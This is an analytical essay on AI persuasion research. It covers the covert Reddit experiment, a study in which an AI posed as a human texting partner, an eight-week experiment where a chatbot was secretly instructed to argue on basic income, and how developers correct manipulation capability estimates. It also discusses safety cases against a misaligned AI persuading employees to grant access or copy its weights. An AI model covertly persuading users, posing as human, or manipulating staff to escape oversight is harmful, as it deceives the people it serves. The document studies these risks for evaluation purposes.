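The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data.

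The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's own account, in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers informed nobody beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The instructions for the model that guessed posters' personal details also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

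In their defence, the researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. In their draft, they named awareness of being observed as a possible source of bias in earlier studies. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) quotes a comment in which they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test AI persuasion realistically, because real manipulators would not announce themselves. They added that none of the experiment's comments argued for harmful positions.

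Critics answered that the experiment was wrong and unnecessary. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities, rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent is low-risk. Others stressed the harm to a forum whose users have to trust that they are arguing with people. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The moderators said they would have refused permission, according to Search Engine Journal. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

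OpenAI's approach avoids the ethical problem but cannot replace an experiment on unaware people. Old posts can show what kinds of questions people ask and which human replies succeeded, but the people who wrote them cannot respond to a new argument. If volunteers judge the AI's replies instead, they know they are taking part in research.

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who has written about AI deception, told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment's main finding, that AI can be more persuasive than most people, agrees with laboratory experiments. This suggests that researchers did not need the Reddit experiment to learn that AI is persuasive, and that study awareness does not reverse the ranking of AI and humans. But awareness could still make the effects much larger or smaller, and the dispute over realism is about their size.

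The experiment also could not test the researchers' claim that awareness biases consented studies. The claim may be true, but without a group of posters who knew about the experiment, the results could not show whether awareness raises persuasion, lowers it or makes no difference.

Another experiment of this kind is now less likely, because the university's ethics committee plans to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. People who run covert campaigns face no such review. Tom Bartlett, who reported the story for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that he doubted anyone would have known about the AI accounts if the researchers had not revealed them. But Reddit had caught some of them, removing 21 of the 34 accounts according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, although the order of events is unclear.

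### A week of messages from a stranger

Scams that depend on a relationship are a harder case, because the deception lasts for weeks and the victim can lose everything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild version with volunteers, mostly from a university community. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two strangers, one a trained member of the research team and the other an AI posing as a person. On the last day, both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

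The AI persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers to install its app, and the human persuaded 18 per cent. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The difference would pass the usual test of significance only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human partners had six hours of training and did the task as part of their normal jobs, so they may have put in less effort than a professional scammer would.

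The volunteers had consented to a study described as being about how people form relationships online, and they understood that the researchers could not disclose everything in advance. They did not know that one partner was an AI or that both would try to win their trust and then use it. However, they knew they were in a study, and the researchers had told them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

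This knowledge may have made the volunteers more compliant. A stranger who suggests an app after a week of messages is less suspicious if a university made the introduction. The 46 per cent figure could therefore be too high for people who meet the same AI on a dating site. But Gressel and colleagues expect their volunteers to be more digitally literate than typical victims, which would make the figure too low. The study had no group who knew that one partner was an AI and no group outside research, so neither error can be estimated.

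The study also shows that asking about suspicion afterwards is unreliable. Several volunteers briefly wondered whether they were talking to an AI, and nearly all of them accepted its excuses. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, a result the researchers attribute to hindsight. Someone who saw only these answers might conclude that the disguise had failed.

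### How large the study-awareness effect could be

| Evidence | What the unaware people did not know | Matched group who knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers, in the review by McCambridge and colleagues | That a study was under way | Yes, but nobody tried to persuade either group |
| Parsons and colleagues | That the study was about phishing | Yes, but both groups knew of the study |
| Lain and colleagues | Which emails were tests | No |
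| Luo and colleagues | That there was a study and, for some, that the caller was a chatbot | Only for the chatbot's identity |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | That there was a study and that an AI was replying | No |
| Gressel and colleagues | That one partner was an AI, and what the study tested | No |

The cells are empty partly for ethical reasons and partly because the study would need so many people. The bias takes many more people to measure than a persuasive effect does, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a conversation moves people by 10 points. An experiment with two groups needs about 200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point change in the effect due to study awareness takes four groups and about 3,100 people, 16 times as many. Half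 of them would have to be unaware of the study, and half of those would be targets of covert persuasion. The Reddit experiment caused a scandal with only 478 usable observations.

The evidence gives some reason to expect that knowing they are in a study has a modest effect on how people respond to persuasion when they do not know what the study is testing. Being in a randomised trial changed health behaviour only slightly on average, and knowing about the study made no difference to the peer reviewers. Informed people had the clearest advantage in the phishing role play, where it came from knowing the subject of the study, which a good cover story can hide.

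The evidence for this is limited to one trial of peer reviewers and a handful of health studies, none of which involved a persuader. It does not settle the direction of the bias.

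## An eight-week field experiment with undisclosed persuasion

A cover story can hide what a study is about, but participants still have the conversation that the researchers want to measure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks, secretly instructed it to argue one side of a political issue, and waited for the issue to come up. Everyone had agreed to take part in research, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of study awareness. It is still the best available evidence on the population effect of covert persuasion, because the results include people who never received the message.

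### How the experiment worked

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers mentioned in the consent form that participants might encounter persuasive information. Participants used an AI chat platform that resembled ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to the platform.

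The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks:

- In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot argued against each participant's view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
- In the overt group (632 people), participants used the same chatbot as the control group, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

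The covert instruction told the model to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. The model could then add one or two sentences making its case on UBI, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to mention UBI. Another model checked each mention, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted it before the participant saw it.

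Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI, had a short chat, and answered the questions again. The covert and control groups chatted about autumn. The researchers measured the covert effect by comparing the covert group's answers before the chat with those of the other two groups combined. They measured the overt effect by comparing the overt and control groups' answers after the chat.

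| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in UBI attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes/no vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the expected direction, but would be right at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The weekly surveys asked one of the UBI questions and showed no detectable effect in any week. The yes/no figures come from an analysis the researchers added later, in which neutral answers count as votes against UBI when the chatbot argued for it.

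The ten-to-one ratio is therefore imprecise, but the overt effect is clearly larger than the covert one. Even the upper end of the interval for the covert effect is less than a fifth of the overt effect.

### Reach and acceptance

In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, since a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and pointed out that almost all existing research measured only acceptance. The field experiment allows an estimate of how much each step contributed to the gap.

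The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4 per cent of them. Over the eight weeks, 60 per cent of the group saw at least one mention. That share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers intervened after five weeks, when only a third had seen one. They put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks.

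Some of these mentions were too hedged to count as persuasion. Velez and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure: whether a participant had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points. If people whom the argument never reached did not change their views, then:

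effect on people reached = effect on everyone assigned ÷ increase in the share reached

This gives 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 SD using the unrounded figures (95 per cent confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). The calculation assumes that the covert instruction affected attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the hedged mentions also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high.

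If low reach had been the only problem, people in the covert group who heard the argument would have moved by 0.36 SD, like those in the overt group, and the covert group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The observed average was about a fifth of that. Low reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of about five comes from the message's smaller effect on the people it reached.

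### Why the people reached moved so little

In the median covert conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it contained 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. But the published averages imply that participants who heard the covert argument had about 2.7 such conversations each, or very roughly 150 words in total. That is not far below the overt chat, although the count leaves out sentences that argued about UBI without naming it, and the overt chat probably had more of those.

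Repeated persuasive conversations do not seem to have made participants more persuaded. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the covert instruction added, to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from repetition.

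A more likely explanation is lack of focus. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and gets two sentences about UBI at the end has little reason to think about them or reply. In the overt chat, UBI was the subject, and the chatbot could answer the participant's objections.

A test that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform before the main experiment supports this explanation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The secret instructions moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. A chatbot with a hidden aim can therefore have a clear effect when the conversation is about the right subject. This effect is not directly comparable with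 the main experiment's, because the topics differed and the comparison group in this test heard arguments for both sides.

How forcefully the chatbot argued may also matter. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit into a conversation, and the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. The covert effect was 0.022 SD among supporters, who heard these arguments, and 0.057 SD among opponents, who heard the more direct case in favour. Supporters were not harder to persuade in general, since the overt conversation moved them by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD. These comparisons are also post hoc, and the covert estimates are too small to support firm conclusions.

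### How quickly the effect faded

The overt group answered the UBI questions immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks before. To see how much the timing mattered, the researchers looked at participants who had recently offered an opening, something they wrote that could have led the covert chatbot to raise UBI. People in every group could offer openings, so the researchers could still compare the covert group with the others.

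| Last opening before the final survey | Average effect on the covert group (SD) | Effect on people reached (SD) | Effect on people reached, as a share of the overt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time or none (all respondents) | 0.034 | 0.068 | 19% |
| Within seven days | 0.059 | 0.087 | 24% |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 | 39% |

The pattern suggests delay accounts for a good part of the gap. Among people with an opening in the last day, the argument had about twice the effect it had among everyone reached. But only 24 per cent of respondents were in this group, and the true effect, estimated at 0.14 SD, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.24. People who discuss money or work the day before a survey may also differ from those who don't, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as causal.

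The overt effect would presumably have faded too. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have remained. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, around 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same were true here, the overt effect would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, which is roughly twice, rather than five times, the effect on people reached by the covert argument.

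### What participants noticed

At the end, participants rated how much they felt the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. The covert group's ratings were 0.13 SD higher than the control group's, and 0.12 SD higher on bias. The overt conversation raised these two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD compared with the placebo chat. The overt chatbot's attempt to persuade was far more obvious to participants, but it still moved them about ten times as much as the covert chatbot did.

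Participants in the overt group might still have moved by more than 0.36 SD if they had not recognised the chatbot's aim. In a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its effect.

The small rise in suspicion hurt the platform. People in the covert group were less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. They did not report less trust or send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week, so message counts were unlikely to reveal any wish to leave.

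### Why the contrast does not isolate awareness

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowing that one faces a persuader, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. The overt conversation was longer, stayed on one subject and came minutes before the final questions, while the covert messages were asides spread over eight weeks. "Overt" also describes how the chatbot behaved, which is different from warning participants beforehand.

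A test of awareness would hold the conversation constant and change only what people know about it. That requires four groups: a brief mention and a focused conversation, each with and without disclosure. Velez and colleagues compared a hidden brief mention with an obvious focused conversation, so their groups differed in both the type of conversation and what people knew about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared focused conversations with and without disclosure. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a brief mention with its purpose disclosed.

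Demand effects probably widen the gap as well. The overt group answered the same three questions immediately before and after the persuasive chat, which gave them a cue to the expected answer. The covert group had no such cue, although the weekly surveys asked about UBI along with other policies and could have given attentive participants a hint. If demand produced a third of the overt effect, the upper end of the range suggested by other experiments, the true overt effect would be about 0.24 SD, still seven times the covert effect.

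Participants had some warning, because the study's consent form mentioned persuasive content. Velez and colleagues list this as a limitation, citing DiGiuseppe and Robison among other evidence that warnings reduce persuasion. However, participants had read the form at least four weeks before the covert persuasion began, and had since used the chatbot for trips and fact-checking without incident.

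Even if the consent form halved the covert effect, as the strongest warnings have done in other experiments, and left the overt effect unchanged, the covert effect without the form would have been about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the overt effect. Awareness may therefore have made the covert chatbot look less persuasive than it would be with unaware users, but it is very unlikely to explain most of the gap.

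### What it costs to start a conversation

Unlike a company that runs a popular assistant, a political campaign has to find an audience, and Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, they found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos and advertisements. In the first, on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be an AI or a human. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has since found that newer models outperform advertisements.

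Next, the team tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. With about five cents of computing per conversation, this came to $3.68 each. If each conversation had the longer-term effect of 5 percentage points, the cost per persuaded voter was:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53. Scale was a greater problem than price, because only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 offer (0.9 per cent) had a conversation with at least two messages. If the conversation moved those people by 5 percentage points, the average effect among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

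Chen and colleagues estimate that conventional persuasion costs $100 per voter, more than a chatbot, but the two estimates rest on different assumptions. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The $100 estimate uses the lowest answer, while the chatbot estimates are calculated as if the whole survey effect carries over. With the median answer, conventional advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and they noticed that people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people recruited through Meta.

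Campaigns that used chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections had similar trouble getting people to talk. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted by text message replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli calls what happens in studies "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already volunteered their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

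People brought their own questions to Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, so it did not have to attract their attention. Its estimated effect of 1 percentage point across everyone assigned is therefore much larger than the 0.04 points implied by the Meta advertisements, though it is also compatible with no effect. Someone seeking covert political influence could gain more from controlling an assistant that people already use than from having a more persuasive model that nobody uses.

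### An old gap between experiments and the field

Researchers have known for decades that experiments find larger persuasive effects than appear in ordinary life. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to reconcile the results of experiments on attitude change with those of public surveys. Jennifer Jerit, Jason Barabas and Scott Clifford returned to the problem in 2013 by running laboratory and field experiments on media effects at the same time. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections and described its persuasive effects as minimal. Kalla also co-authored the covert chatbot experiment and the work on recruitment costs.

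The reasons for this gap still apply when AI does the persuading. Outside a study, people choose what to pay attention to and often avoid politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion still relies on enforced exposure, so it does not measure whether people would accept such outreach.

The choice of participants may add to the gap. Before launching the platform, Velez and colleagues tested both of its models on 1,000 people from Prolific. One persuasive conversation about UBI moved them by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD for the overt conversation with registered voters. A researcher who had run only the Prolific study would have overestimated the effect on these voters by at least half. The voters had also answered questions about UBI many times by the final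 survey, which may have made their opinions firmer and contributed to the difference.

### Whether surveys overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. In their view, a chatbot company would achieve little through subtle persuasion, while open persuasion would alert users, who may leave, and make it easier for regulators to act. Independent auditors could also catch a covert effort by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers become more political.

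They also expect weaker effects on most other political issues, because people have firmer views on them and raise them less often. On their platform, abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems. Roughly 0.7 per cent were about the midterms, even though the experiment ended only weeks before the elections.

The argument is convincing for a provider that slips a political opinion into unrelated chats. It is weaker for a more determined persuader, which the researchers did not test. Their instruction allowed one short mention per conversation and did not tell the model to lie. They also did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources, and they acknowledge that a company willing to do these things might achieve more. Before the experiment came out, Linch (2026) argued in *Current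 AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that ethical limits keep researchers from drawing out everything a model can do, whereas a real manipulator would ignore them. Linch still gives more weight to the weak effects seen in the real world than to the strong ones in experiments.

The choice between subtle and overt persuasion may also be less stark than Velez and colleagues suggest. In the social media test, which falls between the two, the aim was hidden but the conversation stayed on the subject, and attitudes moved five times as much as in the main experiment. The researchers had to pay people to raise that subject, but users raise many others themselves, such as when they ask an assistant which book to buy. In the single-session bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to hide its intent still steered many shoppers to sponsored titles. Low reach therefore protects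 strongly against covert persuasion about abortion, but not about a pension or a medicine that the user is asking about.

A small average effect can also matter when many people use the same assistant. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of the size they found could decide a close election, and that chatbots may have more chances to persuade people as people come to rely on them in more parts of their lives.

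To test the more worrying cases, researchers could repeat the eight-week design with a subject that participants raise themselves, such as which laptop to buy, and randomly vary how hard the chatbot pushes. This would measure how much influence a company can gain by making its chatbot push harder before users notice.

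## Correcting a capability estimate for what participants knew

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, which is a claim about whole populations. A developer preparing to release a model instead needs to know whether a result from volunteers shows that the model cannot manipulate people well enough to cause serious harm. To find out, an evaluator has to estimate what the study would have measured if participants had known as little as the people at risk, then compare that estimate with the developer's limit.

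### How developers judge manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the CCL for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company calls this CCL exploratory and attaches no number to it. It also sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a CCL. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable and does not require a safety case, so underestimating the model's capability could end the inquiry too early.

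Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such assessment. Of 610 consenting participants from Prolific, 421 talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures but did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results "did not near alert thresholds". The company does not give those thresholds or the wording of the consent form, and the report's section on manipulation mentions no adjustment for what participants knew. The company does apply a general safety margin for the limits of its evaluations, and if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it takes precautions as though the model had. A correction for awareness would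 fit into that margin.

What participants knew matters less for the comparison between the two Gemini models than for the comparison with an alert threshold. If awareness halves both models' effects, their ratio stays the same, although the difference between them becomes harder to detect. A halved effect could, however, fall below a threshold that the full effect would exceed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, most of them on the CCL assessment, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. According to Fortune, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests models for critical dangers. In a 2024 Anthropic study, people found arguments by Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as arguments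 by humans.

A developer can also argue that its model refuses to manipulate people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in their tests. These results measure willingness, so they need no correction for participants' awareness, but they don't show how persuasive a willing model could be.

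### What an inability argument requires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that deploying a system in a particular setting carries an acceptable risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) develops a framework for safety cases about manipulation inside AI companies. The concern is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues a goal its developers or users do not share, might persuade an employee to give it more access or to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server.

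Under Dassanayake and colleagues' framework, a developer can argue that the model is unable to manipulate employees, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The inability argument relies most directly on persuasion studies, since they think realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Their example of a suitable standard is 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in less than 0.1 per cent of attempts at each task.

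Even before any correction, meeting that standard with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 independent attempts per task, all of them failures. A study with 421 participants and no successes could rule out only success rates above about 1.1 per cent. If participants' awareness halved the success rate, the evaluator would have to show a rate below 0.05 per cent among them, which would take about 9,200 failed attempts.

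Dassanayake and colleagues address awareness only in their argument about safeguards. That argument requires participants to be at least as susceptible as the most susceptible employee, and it requires the developer to show that knowing the study's purpose or design did not significantly skew their susceptibility. The requirement about awareness should also apply to inability arguments, because a forewarned participant can make a capable model look incapable. It is hard to meet, so evaluators need a way to use studies that fall short of it.

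### When the study disclosed the persuasive aim

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 10 points on the 100-point attitude scale. This number is hypothetical, and it refers to the effect on people whom nobody has warned. In the developer's study, participants read that the AI would try to persuade them, and their opinions moved by 6 points. If a warning removes a share *r* of the effect, then:

effect without the warning = measured effect ÷ (1 − *r*)

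In their pooled experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimated *r* at 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The corrected effect is 6 ÷ 0.519, or about 11.6 points, with a range from 9.5 to 14.8. The correction therefore changes the model's result from a pass to a fail. A measured effect of 6 points exceeds this limit after correction if the warning removed more than 40 per cent of the effect.

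The calculation assumes that the warning in the developer's study removed the same proportion of the effect as the warnings in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide some support for this within politics. Their intent disclosure reduced persuasion on issues where the chatbot was more persuasive and on issues where it was less persuasive, and they found no evidence that the reduction depended on people's initial support for the policy. But they tested only one model with one style of persuasion, and corrections based on other experiments would be quite different.

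| Source of the ratio | Share of the effect removed | 6 points after correction (95 per cent interval of the ratio only) |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, political issues | 48% | 11.6 (9.5 to 14.8) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, political issues | 54% | 13.0 (9.2 to 22.2) |
| Salvi and colleagues, choice of books | 17% | 7.2 (5.8 to 9.4) |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs, Overt version | 16% | 7.1 (4.8 to 12.2) |

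Orchinik and Rand's own data give a different result when pooled by their alternative method, which implies a reduction of about a quarter and would correct 6 points to 8.

The measured effect is uncertain too. If its standard error were 1 point, the combined 95 per cent interval using the 48.1 per cent ratio would run from about 8 to 17 points. This interval does not show that the model exceeds the limit, but the burden of proof lies with the developer, who claims that the model does not exceed it. Under Google DeepMind's rule for uncertain cases, the evaluator would also conclude that the model may have reached the limit.

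The corrected figure of 11.6 points estimates what the same study would have found without the warning. If unwarned participants also resist because they guess the AI's aim, this figure underestimates the effect on someone who suspects nothing.

### When the study disclosed only that the partner was an AI

Suppose instead that the developer told participants they would talk to an AI but didn't mention persuasion. If the people at risk would also know they were using a chatbot, the evidence supports little or no correction. By the interval Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for their AI label, a measured effect of 6 points would correspond to between 5.2 and 7.1 points without the label, and the model passes at either end of that range.

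The verdict is less secure if the threat is an AI that poses as a person. Ballot and colleagues' published figures on health conspiracy theories imply that the AI label removed 45 per cent of the effect. Correcting for that would raise a 6-point estimate to 10.9 points, or to between about 7.5 and 9.2 after allowing for the suspicious participants they excluded. Boissin and colleagues found no clear difference between labels, and Tomaino's experiments suggest that the correction could lower the estimate. An evaluator should therefore specify how the AI would present itself before choosing a correction, because a romance scam needs a correction and advice from a company's own assistant does not.

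### When participants may have tried to please the researchers

A demand effect calls for a correction in the other direction. Suppose a third study conceals the AI's aim and measures 12 points, which is over the limit. Earlier tests suggest demand could plausibly account for up to a third of an immediate change in attitudes. Removing a third leaves 8 points, so the model passes. When researchers asked Prolific participants for a favour, the demand effect was roughly 2.5 points. Removing only that much would leave 9.5 points, and the model would barely pass.

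An evaluator should be more hesitant to subtract a demand effect than to correct for a warning, because subtracting it makes the model look safer and the evidence for its size in AI conversations is indirect. A developer who wants to subtract a demand effect should measure it in the same study, for example by telling randomly assigned groups to expect opposite results. Without such a test, a cautious evaluator would subtract nothing.

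Sometimes both corrections apply, and the order matters. The published values of *r* compare the changes that warned and unwarned people reported, so they already include any demand effects. Dividing by 1 − *r* therefore gives the change that unwarned people would report, and the evaluator should subtract the demand effect afterwards:

estimated effect = measured effect ÷ (1 − *r*) − demand effect among unwarned people

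For the study that measured 6 points after a warning, subtracting a demand effect of 2.5 points from 11.6 leaves 9.1 points. Subtracting it from the measured 6 points first would give 6.7, which is too low. At 9.1, the model passes narrowly, but an evaluator who used the upper end of Orchinik and Rand's interval would get 12.3 and fail it.

The limit has to describe the same quantity as the corrected result. If a developer chose 10 points because real harm seemed likely above that level, the correction is appropriate. But if the number came from an older model's score among equally well-informed participants, awareness has already lowered the limit, and correcting only the new score would make the new model look more dangerous than the old one even if the two were equally persuasive.

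### One employee or a whole electorate

Evidence of weak population effects does not address the threat that Dassanayake and colleagues describe. Voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but an employee who uses an AI for hours every day is already talking to it. Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world, but also mentions that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world alone. A campaign's low response rate is not evidence against that possibility.

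The average conversation effect can mislead here as well. An average of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest did not move. An AI that needs one employee's password benefits much more from the second pattern. It may also get many attempts. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the company, but a very low success rate can still be too high.

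A correction for average attitudes may also be too small for rare, extreme reactions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that changes in opinion follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a person does something harmful only after moving by at least 70. If the average change were 6 points, 0.07 per cent of people would reach that threshold, compared with 0.19 per cent if the average were 12. Doubling the average would make the harmful act almost three times as likely and take the model past the 0.1 per cent standard. A study of this threat should therefore count harmful acts rather than convert an average into a probability.

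The conversation effect alone is a misleading measure of mass influence, because even a large effect moves a population very little if few people talk to the model. If a model moved people by 11.6 points but only 0.9 per cent of those targeted talked to it, as with Chen and colleagues' most successful advertisement, the population effect would be about 0.1 points. An assistant that reached 60 per cent of its users and moved them by only 1 point would have a population effect of 0.6 points, about six times as large. A low conversation effect therefore does not rule out mass influence by a popular assistant.

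Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as a misuse risk and defines that risk in terms of large-scale harm. Once a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse, it must have adequate deployment safeguards before external release, but not before internal use. The manipulation threshold therefore doesn't fit the case of the manipulated employee well, although the framework covers misalignment separately, through a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

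### Fraud, coercion and long relationships

The main objection to all these corrections is that the best estimates of *r* come from short conversations about politics, while the most serious harms may not involve such conversations. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of disclosure depends on the context and the outcome. In one of the studies they cite, labels on synthetic social media posts changed what people believed about AI's involvement but hardly changed how they engaged with the posts. A single ratio is therefore unlikely to fit every case.

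Fraud could need a much larger correction, because it depends on the victim not knowing what is happening. If a warning removed 90 per cent of a scam's effect, the evaluator would have to multiply the result from a warned group by ten. At 95 per cent the multiplier would be 20, so a small error in *r* could double the estimate. Such a study would provide almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the evaluator should ask for one that conceals the aim.

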